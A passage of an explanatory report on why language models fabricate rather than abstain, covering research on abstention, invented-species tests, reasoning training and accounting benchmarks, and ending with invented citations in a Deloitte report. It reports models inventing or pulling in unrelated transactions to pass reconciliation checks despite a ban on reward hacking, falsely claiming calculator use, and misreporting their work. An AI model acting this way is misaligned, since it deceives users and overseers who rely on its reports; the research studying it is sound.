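A positive margin means that the model is about to answer rather than abstain. The scores are logarithmic, so a margin of 3.25, which one model had on an unanswerable question, makes the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the margin tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, so it partly reflected whether a question could be answered. But it was still positive on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

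Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often fail to outweigh them. Strengthening the second group cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. A small classifier using the activity of all these components did better on both kinds of question, choosing correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. The models therefore contained useful information about what they could answer that their replies did not reflect.

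This account seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which the model declines to answer by default and familiarity with the subject overrides that default. The two teams studied different models and measured different things, so both may be right. They agree that whether a model answers depends only partly on whether it has the answer.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds evidence for that separation. On 784 factual questions, the very small model Qwen3-1.7B abstained 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about recent events mention a year, which can serve as a cue to abstain, but the questions about obscure older facts lack that cue. Kazei could push the model's internal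 state so that most wrong answers began like abstentions, but only about a third of those replies ended as abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Pushing it the opposite way turned most abstentions into false answers and left the correct answers unchanged.

### Four routes from an unsuitable task to an invention

In the simplest case, the question leaves out a fact the model needs, and the model makes one up. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A reply of 100 mg relies on an invented weight of 20 kg, and checking the arithmetic would not expose the problem because the calculation is correct for that weight.

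A question can also contain a false premise. If a pupil asks in which year Marie Curie gave back her Nobel Prize, any year would be wrong, because she never gave it back. The model is still likely to reply with a year because the question asks for one. The mechanism that blocks answers about unknown people would probably not help, since Curie's name is very familiar. A good reply has to correct the premise, which is harder than admitting to not knowing a date.

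Sometimes the required output format does not let a model abstain. If a museum uses a model to catalogue its collection and the software accepts only a four-digit year for each object, the model will give a year even for an undated bowl. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested the effect of such a format on science agents by withdrawing the data they needed. In some runs, each question included the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". Across three Claude models and 18 tasks, adding this option raised a measure of how far the agents' answers responded to the missing data from 0.25 to 0.44. The format was therefore part of the problem, which a museum could easily address by adding an "unknown" box, but many agents still answered even when they could abstain.

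The fourth route to fabrication is an instruction to finish the task. If someone tells a household robot to bring the red mug from the kitchen and there is no red mug, the robot should say so. A model that treats completion as the only acceptable result may instead produce a plan for fetching a mug that isn't there. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 robot instructions to test whether models abstain when they should. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39% of them, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9%. A model built specifically for planning robot actions abstained on 16.5%, so a specialised product isn't necessarily better at detecting that a task is impossible.

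### Two hundred species that do not exist

Databases of bacteria have many gaps, and a general-purpose model looks like a quick way to fill them. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested whether such models can tell when there is nothing to fill in. They invented 200 species names, 50 of each of four kinds:

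| Kind of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Invented Latin | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species name | *Temporibacter coli* |

The researchers gave the names to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025, without search tools or worked examples. They asked each model to rate the available knowledge about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species was not real or no information was available. They counted any answer other than "NA" as a hallucination.

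Of 11,399 replies, 66% were "NA", 34% rated a species that does not exist, and the remaining 38 were technical failures. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% of names for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. It was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4.

A model that is allowed to abstain may still answer. Münch and colleagues also tried three versions of the prompt, and only the two longer ones offered "NA". Llama 3 8B rated 98% of the invented species with the shortest prompt, 97.5% with the middle one, and 74% with the longest, which defined each rating by numbers of articles and genomes. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did well with all three.

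The test is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the prompt includes a warning that a name may not be real. It is also strict, because a rating of "limited" counts as a hallucination just as "extensive" does. The test covers only how much is known about the species, so a model that passes could still invent the traits of a real one.

A low rate of fabricated answers about invented names is therefore not enough to choose a model for specialist work. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, but it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did, so part of its success came from answering "NA" more often in general. When the researchers compared 31 models on the traits of 3,876 real species, no model was best on every trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, about 77% on a scale that weights each category of a trait equally. The small GPT-4.1-nano led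 on cell shape with 92%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the newer Claude Sonnet 4 on biosafety level, the degree of laboratory containment a species needs. The models averaged 53% on whether a species forms biofilms, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would score 50%. Larger models were more accurate on average, but a laboratory that chose by size or release date could easily pick the wrong model for its task.

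Some of the errors resemble the Karpathy case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put *Brucella cytisi* in the high-risk biosafety level 3, although it belongs in level 1. Biologists had only recently moved the species into *Brucella*, a genus that includes dangerous pathogens, and the researchers think the model based its answer on those related species. This is an ordinary error about a real species, but a laboratory could act on it as readily as on a fabrication.

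The models' ratings of their own knowledge partly predicted their accuracy, which averaged 73% on species where a model rated its knowledge "limited" and 80% where it chose "extensive". For Gram staining, a basic test that divides bacteria into two groups, keeping only the "extensive" cases raised accuracy from 70% to 98%. For tolerance of extreme environments, the same filter lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, so users would have to check it separately for each trait. Newer models have replaced many of those in the study, and its ranking will soon be out of date. Results also varied widely between models given the same prompt, so testing a model before buying it is more useful than relying on its score in the study.

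### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct results. Using AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so that each pair differed mainly in the reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the fields in which they had trained most. When allowed to write out more working, one of them, s1.1, became more accurate on answerable questions but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often.

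The models often expressed doubt in their working that they left out of the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and human preferences, and fell after the last, which rewarded verifiably correct results. They suspect that such rewards push models towards definite answers, much as accuracy scores do. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, described the situations that call for abstention. The automatic grader agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old.

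Later results are mostly similar. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters correctly abstained less often when prompted to reason. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 figures, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium, which suggests that leading models still have the problem.

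The harm seems to come from what the training rewards, and further training can undo much of it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to report it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used a single unanswerable question to train a model to act on what it detected. It gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to abstain where appropriate, and trained the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities. Cases in which the model detected a faulty premise but answered anyway fell nearly tenfold, while its ability to detect such premises did not change.

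When information is missing, asking for it or giving a conditional answer can be more useful than abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a training method that gives the highest reward for asking for the missing fact, the next highest for an answer conditional on that fact, and a lower one for abstaining. The method penalises unsupported assumptions. For the dog owner, a conditional answer would be "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs", which is more helpful than "I don't know" and doesn't invent any information.

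### Claims of actions that did not happen

A model that lacks a tool can also invent claims about its own work. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. In one reply, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. In their Transformer Circuits Thread account, the researchers reported no sign of a real calculation behind the number, though their method could have missed one. When the user supplied an answer to check, the model worked backwards from it and presented steps that led to that answer, which a reader could mistake for independent confirmation.

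Training models to reason can make them more likely to claim they used a tool when they didn't. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which models received requests that needed a tool, but had either no tool or only an unsuitable one. The models invented tool use more often after reasoning training, even when that training consisted only of school mathematics without tools. Instructions in the prompt helped little. Training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced the inventions but also made the model less useful. Yin and colleagues also found that reasoning training had disrupted the internal signals related to tool reliability, so it may damage the model's internal warning rather than just cause the model to ignore it.

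File-review tests by Smyth and colleagues showed that in 2026, agents built on leading models still made false claims about their work. Those agents had the tools they needed, so access to a tool does not by itself prevent an agent from falsely reporting that it used the tool.

### What search and tools repair

A search tool fixes the most basic problem, which is that the model lacks the information. Someone who wants to know whether *Solispira lumina* exists can look it up in the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature, a curated database of bacterial names, without using a language model. Search also makes a reply easier to check, because a reader can compare it with the passage it was based on.

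A model that can search for information can still go wrong in three ways. Suppose a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten the handlebar bolts on a 2024 bicycle. The search may return the wrong passage, such as one from the 2021 manual. It may return the right page, but the model copies the figure for the seat post. Or the manufacturer may not have put the manual online, and the model may fill the gap with a typical value. The first two are ordinary errors, but the third is a fabrication if the model presents the value as the manufacturer's.

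Nguyen and colleagues tested models with both wrong and missing passages. In one dataset, the passage looked relevant but did not contain the answer, and in another, the researchers had removed a necessary document. The models' internal margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions least well in a test with relevant-looking passages and best in a test with missing documents. These results came from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a passage on the right subject would be harder to reject than an obvious gap.

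More searching does not help when a model misreads a passage, because it already has the right one. A calculator helps only if the model enters the right numbers and reports the result it got. A tool may also return an error or unreadable text, as in the banking example from Sethi and colleagues, and the model must then again either abstain or invent an answer.

### What specialist fine-tuning changes

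Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on examples from a particular field or of a particular behaviour. It can clearly teach a model to abstain from answering. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, adding examples that encourage abstention improved the model's factual accuracy. The "unknown name" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found existed before post-training, so this training probably taught the chat version to use a signal the model already had.

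Teaching new facts is riskier. If the example answers contain details the model did not learn in pretraining, the training rewards it for stating specifics it has no basis for, and it may do the same on other questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studied fine-tuning limited to what the model has already learned. One version, Recall Rewrite, was much better at abstaining on questions with false premises and questions about invented concepts. This fits the worry about new facts but is indirect evidence. Recall Rewrite also abstained most often on ordinary factual questions, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

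Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence that fine-tuning can do harm. Training it on example answers improved abstention in most situations but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. A specialist dataset that gives every question a complete answer could have the same effect, whether or not its facts are new to the model.

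High scores after fine-tuning can also mislead. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports that models fine-tuned to recognise unanswerable questions about a scene scored well, but their results barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones or removed them. The models had learned that questions with certain words, such as "who" and "design", tended to be unanswerable, so they gave the same reply whatever the scene contained.

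On this evidence, fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a model when to abstain than to teaching it facts. A specialist user can include the facts with each question, where a reader can check them. Even training a model to abstain in one field may not carry over to another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the parts of a network whose activity predicts hallucination differ between fields of knowledge. Kazei trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct, then tested them on other question sets. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over a simple baseline, while those for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

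## Invented entries and figures in accounts and financial analysis

In July 2025, the New York company Penrose reported behaviour in a test on real accounts similar to that of the imaginary chatbot that invented a $1,970 card payment to balance the bicycle shop's books. In the test, called AccountingBench, language models closed a software company's books for each month of a year. Closing the books means entering everything that happened in the month, reconciling the accounts with outside records such as bank statements, and settling the final balances. Newer models have since replaced the ones Penrose tested, so the scores are out of date, but the test still shows unusually clearly how a false entry gets into a ledger.

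### A year of real books

The company sold software by subscription and had millions of dollars in revenue. Its records came from the services it used for customer payments, company cards, payroll and banking. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, members of the Penrose team said the models could query these records and write programs to analyse them. The team also supplied the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions, which showed, for example, how the company had recorded its web-hosting bills. The models began each month with a fresh context but could look up their earlier decisions. They also had to pass reconciliation checks, which meant that if the ledger and the bank statement differed, the model had to identify the transactions that made up the difference.

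Penrose compared the results with books prepared by a certified accountant. According to the team's announcement, Claude 4 and Grok 4 were within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, as quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Penrose ran each model three times and charted only the most accurate run, so a typical run was presumably worse.

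The team attributed the good start to clean opening balances and to past transactions that the models could copy. No lender or tax office relied on these books, but an error left at the end of one month carried into the next. In one case, the opening balance of a bank account differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. When balances did not match, the models tended either to do nothing or to enter the new month's transactions without removing duplicates, which made the gap harder to explain a month later. Claude also tended to stop using a program for the rest of a session after the program had failed two or three times, even when Claude had just fixed the fault.

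Some of the mistakes were ordinary errors, unlike the entries that let the models pass the reconciliation checks. For example, Claude recorded a hosting bill as a software subscription, when it belonged with the direct costs of providing the company's service. The bill was real, and anyone who looked it up could move it to the right account.

### A mistaken guess or a way past the check

Penrose's report, quoted in the Hacker News discussion, describes models passing the checks without explaining the difference by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". One model's log contains the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Pulling in a real but unrelated transaction is still a hallucination, because the claim that it caused the difference is false. It may be harder to catch than an invented transaction, because a clerk who looks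 up the payment will find it.

Unrelated transactions can easily add up to the difference between a ledger and a bank statement. Suppose the difference is $7,412.36, and the ledger holds 200 transactions spread evenly between zero and $5,000. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them but only 1.5 million possible totals, to the cent. Some set of three will therefore probably match the difference by coincidence, and a short program can find it in seconds. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that those transactions explain the difference. An accountant would also ask who received each payment, when, and why the bank had no record of it.

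The logged model in AccountingBench was looking for a transaction because of its amount. Most of the models' explanations would have failed the check if they had been guesses at the cause of a difference, since a transaction picked at random seldom matches to the cent. A member of the Penrose team described the errors as closer to "reward hacking", which means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, than to pure hallucination. The prompt explicitly forbade reward hacking, and the team found that this helped at first but that the models eventually ignored the instruction.

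This evidence favours an attempt to satisfy the check over a mistaken guess, though the two partly overlap. The model did not know the real cause of the difference, and the check gave the exact figure that a false explanation had to produce. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. It is unclear how common the behaviour was, since the evidence consists of Penrose's description and selected log entries, with no count of false transactions against other errors.

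Giving a model more information should reduce guessing, but the model may not use that information if it is trying to get past a check by any means. Penrose's check would have been harder to pass dishonestly if it had compared each explanation with the dates and payees in the bank's records.

Human bookkeepers also make entries, called plugs, just to force a balance. One participant in the discussion said plugs were common, though not acceptable. If a plug is labelled "unexplained difference", the next reader at least knows where to look. The models in AccountingBench instead gave explanations that made the difference look resolved.

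### From a pile of documents to a balance sheet

With real businesses' accounts, it can be hard to tell which step a model got wrong. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *FinBalance* by creating fictional businesses whose correct accounts they could calculate exactly.

Each of the 710 records in the test contains one business's paperwork for a month, quarter or year. The model receives invoices, bank statements, contracts and similar documents as plain text, along with opening balances and a list of permitted account names. The easiest records have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest 25 to 35, and some are irrelevant. The model must return journal entries that cite their supporting documents, a closing balance sheet, and a statement of whether the documents contradict each other.

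One of the harder records includes a purchase by a manufacturer from a supplier that charges in pounds. The invoice is for £37,480.16. At the exchange rate on the day of the bill, $1.3234 to the pound, the company owes $49,601.24. By the time it pays, a pound costs $1.3720, and $51,422.78 leaves the bank. The correct answer needs three entries:

| Event | Debit | Credit | Documents to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
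| Supplier bills for materials | Raw materials $49,601.24 | Owed to supplier $49,601.24 | Invoice, exchange-rate notice |
| Company settles the debt | Owed to supplier $49,601.24 | Bank $49,601.24 | Payment advice, invoice |
| Pound has risen in the meantime | Exchange loss $1,821.54 | Bank $1,821.54 | Payment advice, invoice |

The researchers wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules themselves, and a program combined them into records and worked out the answers. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 records, rejected none and asked for minor fixes to seven. The documents are cleaner than real paperwork, with no handwriting or missing pages, and the rules leave no room for the policy choices accountants often have to make. A model that does badly on these records is therefore unlikely to do better with a real company's files.

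### Totals that do not follow from the entries

For the 480 records without contradictions, Tumpati and colleagues checked whether the balance sheet the model reported was exactly right. They also had a program apply the model's journal entries to the opening balances and checked whether the resulting balance sheet was right.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet implied by its entries correct | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
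|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

The bottom four models show gaps of 26 to 41 percentage points between the two scores. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in almost half of the records, but the balance sheet it reported was right in only about one in fifteen. Grok 4.3 has a small gap, but it left out most of the expected entries.

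A reported total that contradicts the model's own entries is a hallucination in the broad sense. It is also a fabrication if the model wrote a plausible figure without adding up the entries, but an ordinary error if the model added them incorrectly. The output alone would not show which had happened. Tumpati and colleagues ran five of the six models with reasoning turned off, so these had little or no room to work out the totals before writing them. GPT-5, which ran at low reasoning effort, had no gap. Invented totals are therefore a plausible explanation for part of the gap, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

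Whatever the cause, a company can easily close the gap by having ordinary accounting software calculate the balance sheet from the entries, instead of letting a chatbot write the totals. Errors in the entries are harder to fix. Even the best set of entries led to the right balance sheet only 54.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash reported the correct balance sheet for 95% of the easiest records and 2% of the hardest.

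### Correct amounts with the wrong documents

Tumpati and colleagues studied the 143-record sample more closely, mainly with Gemini 3 Flash. Among that model's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. The scoring was strict enough that, in the example of the British supplier, an entry for the materials that cited the invoice but not the exchange-rate notice would count as wrong. Two finance professionals independently rated the references in 25 of the answer keys. They gave the same rating for only 18, though neither found any of the references unacceptable. A bookkeeper would probably accept some of the citations counted as wrong.

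Strict scoring can't fully explain the rate, however. A prompt that put more emphasis on correct citation lowered it by 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. The model was evidently looking for a suitable document to cite but picking the wrong one from among similar documents.

Citing the wrong invoice is an ordinary error, unlike citing one that does not exist, but it makes invented invoices harder to detect. A clerk who often finds the wrong invoice cited for a correct amount will soon start to treat a missing invoice as another filing error.

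FinBalance also sorts Gemini 3 Flash's errors on all 480 consistent records. Wrong citations affected 3,890 entries. The model left out 1,033 expected entries, added 584 that were not in the answer key, got 202 amounts wrong and chose the wrong account 85 times. Any invented transactions are most likely among the 584 additions, along with entries based on irrelevant documents and real transactions that the model divided differently from the answer key. Inventions were therefore probably a small part of this model's errors, although FinBalance does not count them separately.

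### When no balance sheet is right

Each of the other 230 records contains a deliberate contradiction, with ten records for each of 23 kinds. In one, the invoice charges no tax even though the customer's tax-exemption certificate has expired and another document gives California's rate as 8.25%. The right answer is to report the contradiction, name its kind and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty, because completing the balance sheet would depend on a decision that nobody at the company had made.

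The six models made 1,380 attempts at these records, detecting a contradiction in 1,110 (80%) and identifying the right kind in 994 (72%). They correctly identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the transactions listed, but only 23% of the claims to recover tax that the supplier's documents did not support. They identified 60% of the invoices whose lines, tax and total did not add up, an error that a simple spreadsheet formula would have caught every time.

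Every answer in FinBalance has a field for reporting contradictions, and about a third of the records contain a contradiction. Ordinary use is harder in this respect, because accounting software that accepts only completed entries has no such field. That probably makes models less likely to abstain, as it did for the science agents.

### How a ledger check can hide a contradiction

Tumpati and colleagues tried to make models' reported balance sheets match their entries by showing the models where the two differed. A program applied the model's entries, compared the result with its reported balance sheet and sent back the sections that disagreed. One message listed current assets (cash and anything the business expects to turn into cash within a year) as $48,500 in the reported balance sheet and $51,300 according to the entries, a difference of $2,800. The message did not give the correct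 figure, and the model had one chance to revise its answer.

Suppose the model had simply missed a $2,800 item when adding up. Including that item would raise current assets to $51,300, and the balance sheet would then be correct if the entries were correct.

But the same difference could come from a faulty invoice. The lines of a sales invoice might add up to $7,200 while its stated total is $10,000. If the model enters $10,000 as owed by the customer but uses $7,200 in the balance sheet, the $2,800 difference is a sign of the contradiction in the invoice. Raising current assets to $51,300 makes the totals agree and removes that sign. The model should instead stop and ask which figure is correct, but the message concerns only the totals and gives it no reason to look at the invoice again.

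On the 143-record sample, the feedback raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also lowered the share of contradictions they identified correctly, by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. The sample has only 23 contradictory records, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 records, and Gemini's loss could easily be due to chance. With a second round of feedback, Gemini's gain grew slightly to 36 points and its loss grew to 22 points, or 5 records.

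Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback steers models towards reconciling the figures when they should be checking whether the documents conflict. AccountingBench had the same weakness, since a model could pass either test by making the numbers agree, whether or not the agreement was justified. Checking the documents for contradictions in a separate step, before balancing the figures, would probably avoid some of the harm.

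The feedback is still useful for consistent records. On 45 records where Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback corrected 84% of the balance sheets. Generating three answers and having a program select the most consistent one corrected only 29%.

### Month-end work at ten fictional companies

FinBalance gives the model all the documents. Bookkeepers usually have to find them first, and *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes this step. Its 160 tasks are set at ten fictional companies at month-end. They include reconciling accounts, entering transactions, explaining differences from the budget, and calculating costs that belong to the month but have not yet been billed. A task needs seven or eight files on average, and experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

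The test comes from two companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Mercor supplies AI developers with experts who write training and test material, and Ramp sells finance software that includes an accounting agent. The paper concludes that progress will come mainly from better models, through training specific to accounting, a conclusion that suits Mercor's business. However, the researchers published ten sample tasks with their files and grading criteria. When outside experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, they disagreed with the official answers on only 3 of 276 criteria.

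Nine models tried each task eight times. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria on average, 56.4%, but completed only 9.5% of the tasks correctly on a single attempt. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved the most tasks at least once in eight attempts, 21.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the largest share in all eight attempts, 2.6%. For 93 of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt, though Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* adds that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of them. The researchers started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies on which three leading models did worst, so these figures don't describe ordinary bookkeeping.

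Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models inside software modelled on the system Ramp uses for its own agents. The average score rose by only 1.2 points, which was not enough to make the models reliable at accounting.

One of the sample tasks shows how a reply can mislead without inventing anything. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the firm's ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, so the model reported that they agreed and the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense when they belonged in the account for client costs. The two records agreed because both left out these fees. The model had found the relevant bills but had not opened the document that set the rule for them. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

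### Why so few of the failures look like inventions

Benchek and colleagues took 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and used a language model to classify each failure. It attributed 53 (72%) to faulty reasoning, 10 to not finding information, 8 to not following instructions and 3 to poor planning. The models often found the right files and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong rule or dropped a correct result before the final answer. None of the 74 was classified as attributing information to a source that doesn't contain it or as presenting an answer with more certainty than the evidence allows, although both labels were available.

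This is good evidence that leading models fail at hard accounting tasks mainly for reasons other than fabrication. It is weaker evidence that they rarely fabricate, partly because each attempt received only one label, which could have hidden a fabrication that accompanied a more basic mistake. The researchers had also removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question, because there were few of them and a person would have had to answer the model's questions. But missing information is one of the main causes of fabrication, so the researchers would have been most likely to find it in those tasks.

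Even among the 74, faulty reasoning can be hard to distinguish from invention. At one fictional organisation, $15,000 was available only with a donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as that permission and released the money. Benchek and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure, and the report was real. But if the model replied that the donor had agreed in writing, it described a permission that did not exist, and a bookkeeper who acted on that reply would be as misled as by a fabricated letter.

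### Newer models on shorter tasks

The highest score has since risen from 56.4% to 71.5%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports the newer score on a set of 100 tasks, so the rise may partly reflect a different selection of tasks.

Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that twelve junior accountants hired by Mercor averaged about 37% on simplified versions of APEX-Accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts at four tasks and finished each attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

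The poor results of 2025 are therefore out of date for well-defined tasks of moderate length. But twenty perfect attempts are too few to rule out occasional failures, and the tasks do not reproduce the conditions in which models went wrong on AccountingBench, where an error in one month carried over into the next. The accountants' scores are also a reminder that books kept by people contain many mistakes.

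### Figures in financial analysis

Financial analysts start from accounts that others have finished, and they often ask about facts that a company has not published. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests models on financial analysts' research tasks. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%.

An accuracy score of this kind doesn't distinguish between abstention, ordinary error and fabrication, but the difference matters a great deal to an analyst. Suppose someone asks for the profit margin of a company's medical division, and the company publishes the division's revenue of $400 million but not its profit. A model could abstain. It could give the margin of the whole company, an ordinary error that anyone with the annual report could spot. Or it could fabricate a margin of 14.2%. The analyst would then calculate a profit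 of $56.8 million and, at ten times profit, value the division at $568 million. If the true margin were 9%, the same method would give $360 million. As with the dose for the dog, checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

Language models can invent explanations as well as figures. In APEX-Accounting, the tasks on differences from the budget require models to explain the causes, and the best model met 57.2% of the criteria. If a model falsely attributed a rise in repair costs to a burst pipe, the totals would stay the same, so reconciling the accounts would not reveal the error. Only an invoice or someone who was there could confirm the cause.

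### Where AI-assisted bookkeeping has helped

Accountants who use AI as an assistant report better results than tests of unsupervised models might suggest. Public Accountant describes a Stanford and MIT study of firms with AI-enabled bookkeeping software. On average, accountants using the software finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to client communication and quality checks. Their ledgers contained 12% more detail, and quality did not fall. Benchek and colleagues also cite a Stanford survey by Choi and Xie, which found that AI improved the quality of work for the 277 accountants surveyed, although they worried about data security and their jobs.

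These findings are consistent with the test results, because the accountants could review and correct the software's output. More detail in a ledger doesn't show that the entries are true, since invented entries also add detail. How accountants use the time they save on data entry is a more useful sign. If they spend some of it checking, a firm can gain speed without relying on entries that nobody has looked at.

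Software can also prevent a model from inventing accounts by rejecting any category that is not on the client's list of accounts, though the model can still choose the wrong one from the list. Digits, which sells AI accounting software with this restriction, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. According to Public Accountant, no general-purpose model put more than 70% of the transactions in the right category. Digits reported a higher score for its own system, but a vendor's comparison deserves caution.

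Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, tested an open-weight model on a British value-added tax return, using 59 transactions from one quarter of the books of Vineyard Finance, which makes the bookkeeping product Toot. The model entered them into accounting software in 68 minutes, at a cost of $2.73. The tax due came to within 7 pence of the figure in the return people had prepared. A small net difference could hide larger errors that cancel out, but Kurkiewicz also scored six details of each transaction, and a review of the model's reasoning and actions found no overt cheating.

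This was a single run on one company's books, by a business that sells such software. The model's task was also easier than that of the people who prepared the original return. They had searched mailboxes for invoices, asked suppliers for missing ones and worked out circumstances that the bank records did not explain. The model received the invoices and notes on those circumstances, so it rarely had to fill in missing information.

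## Invented sources in reports by accounting and consulting firms

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and journalists found invented or garbled references in publications by the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the consultancy Accenture. Whereas the model that entered Vineyard Finance's transactions had the invoices it needed, a consultant may ask a model for a study to support a sentence already in the draft, whether or not such a study exists. Most of the publications were promotional, but governments had paid Deloitte for two of them.

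### Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which software automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. A contract document from the Australian Department of Finance describes the main task as comparing the system's code with legislation and policy. Deloitte had to deliver a statement of assurance about the system and a final report with options for improving it. The fee was A$440,000 (about US$290,000).

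The department published the report on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte found widespread problems, including what People Matters calls a serious disconnect between the law and the software meant to enforce it.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of. Its title suggested a subject outside her field. Rudge alerted the media, and the first newspaper story appeared in late August, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors, including papers that the named experts had never written and an invented quotation from a Federal Court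 judgment. Particle.news' *Deloitte to Partially Refund Fee After AI Errors in Australian Welfare Review* identifies the judge as Jennifer Davies, whose name Deloitte had also misspelled.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, did its own check of the report's 141 citations. It counted more than 30 problems and classified 19 citations, or 13%, as hallucinated.

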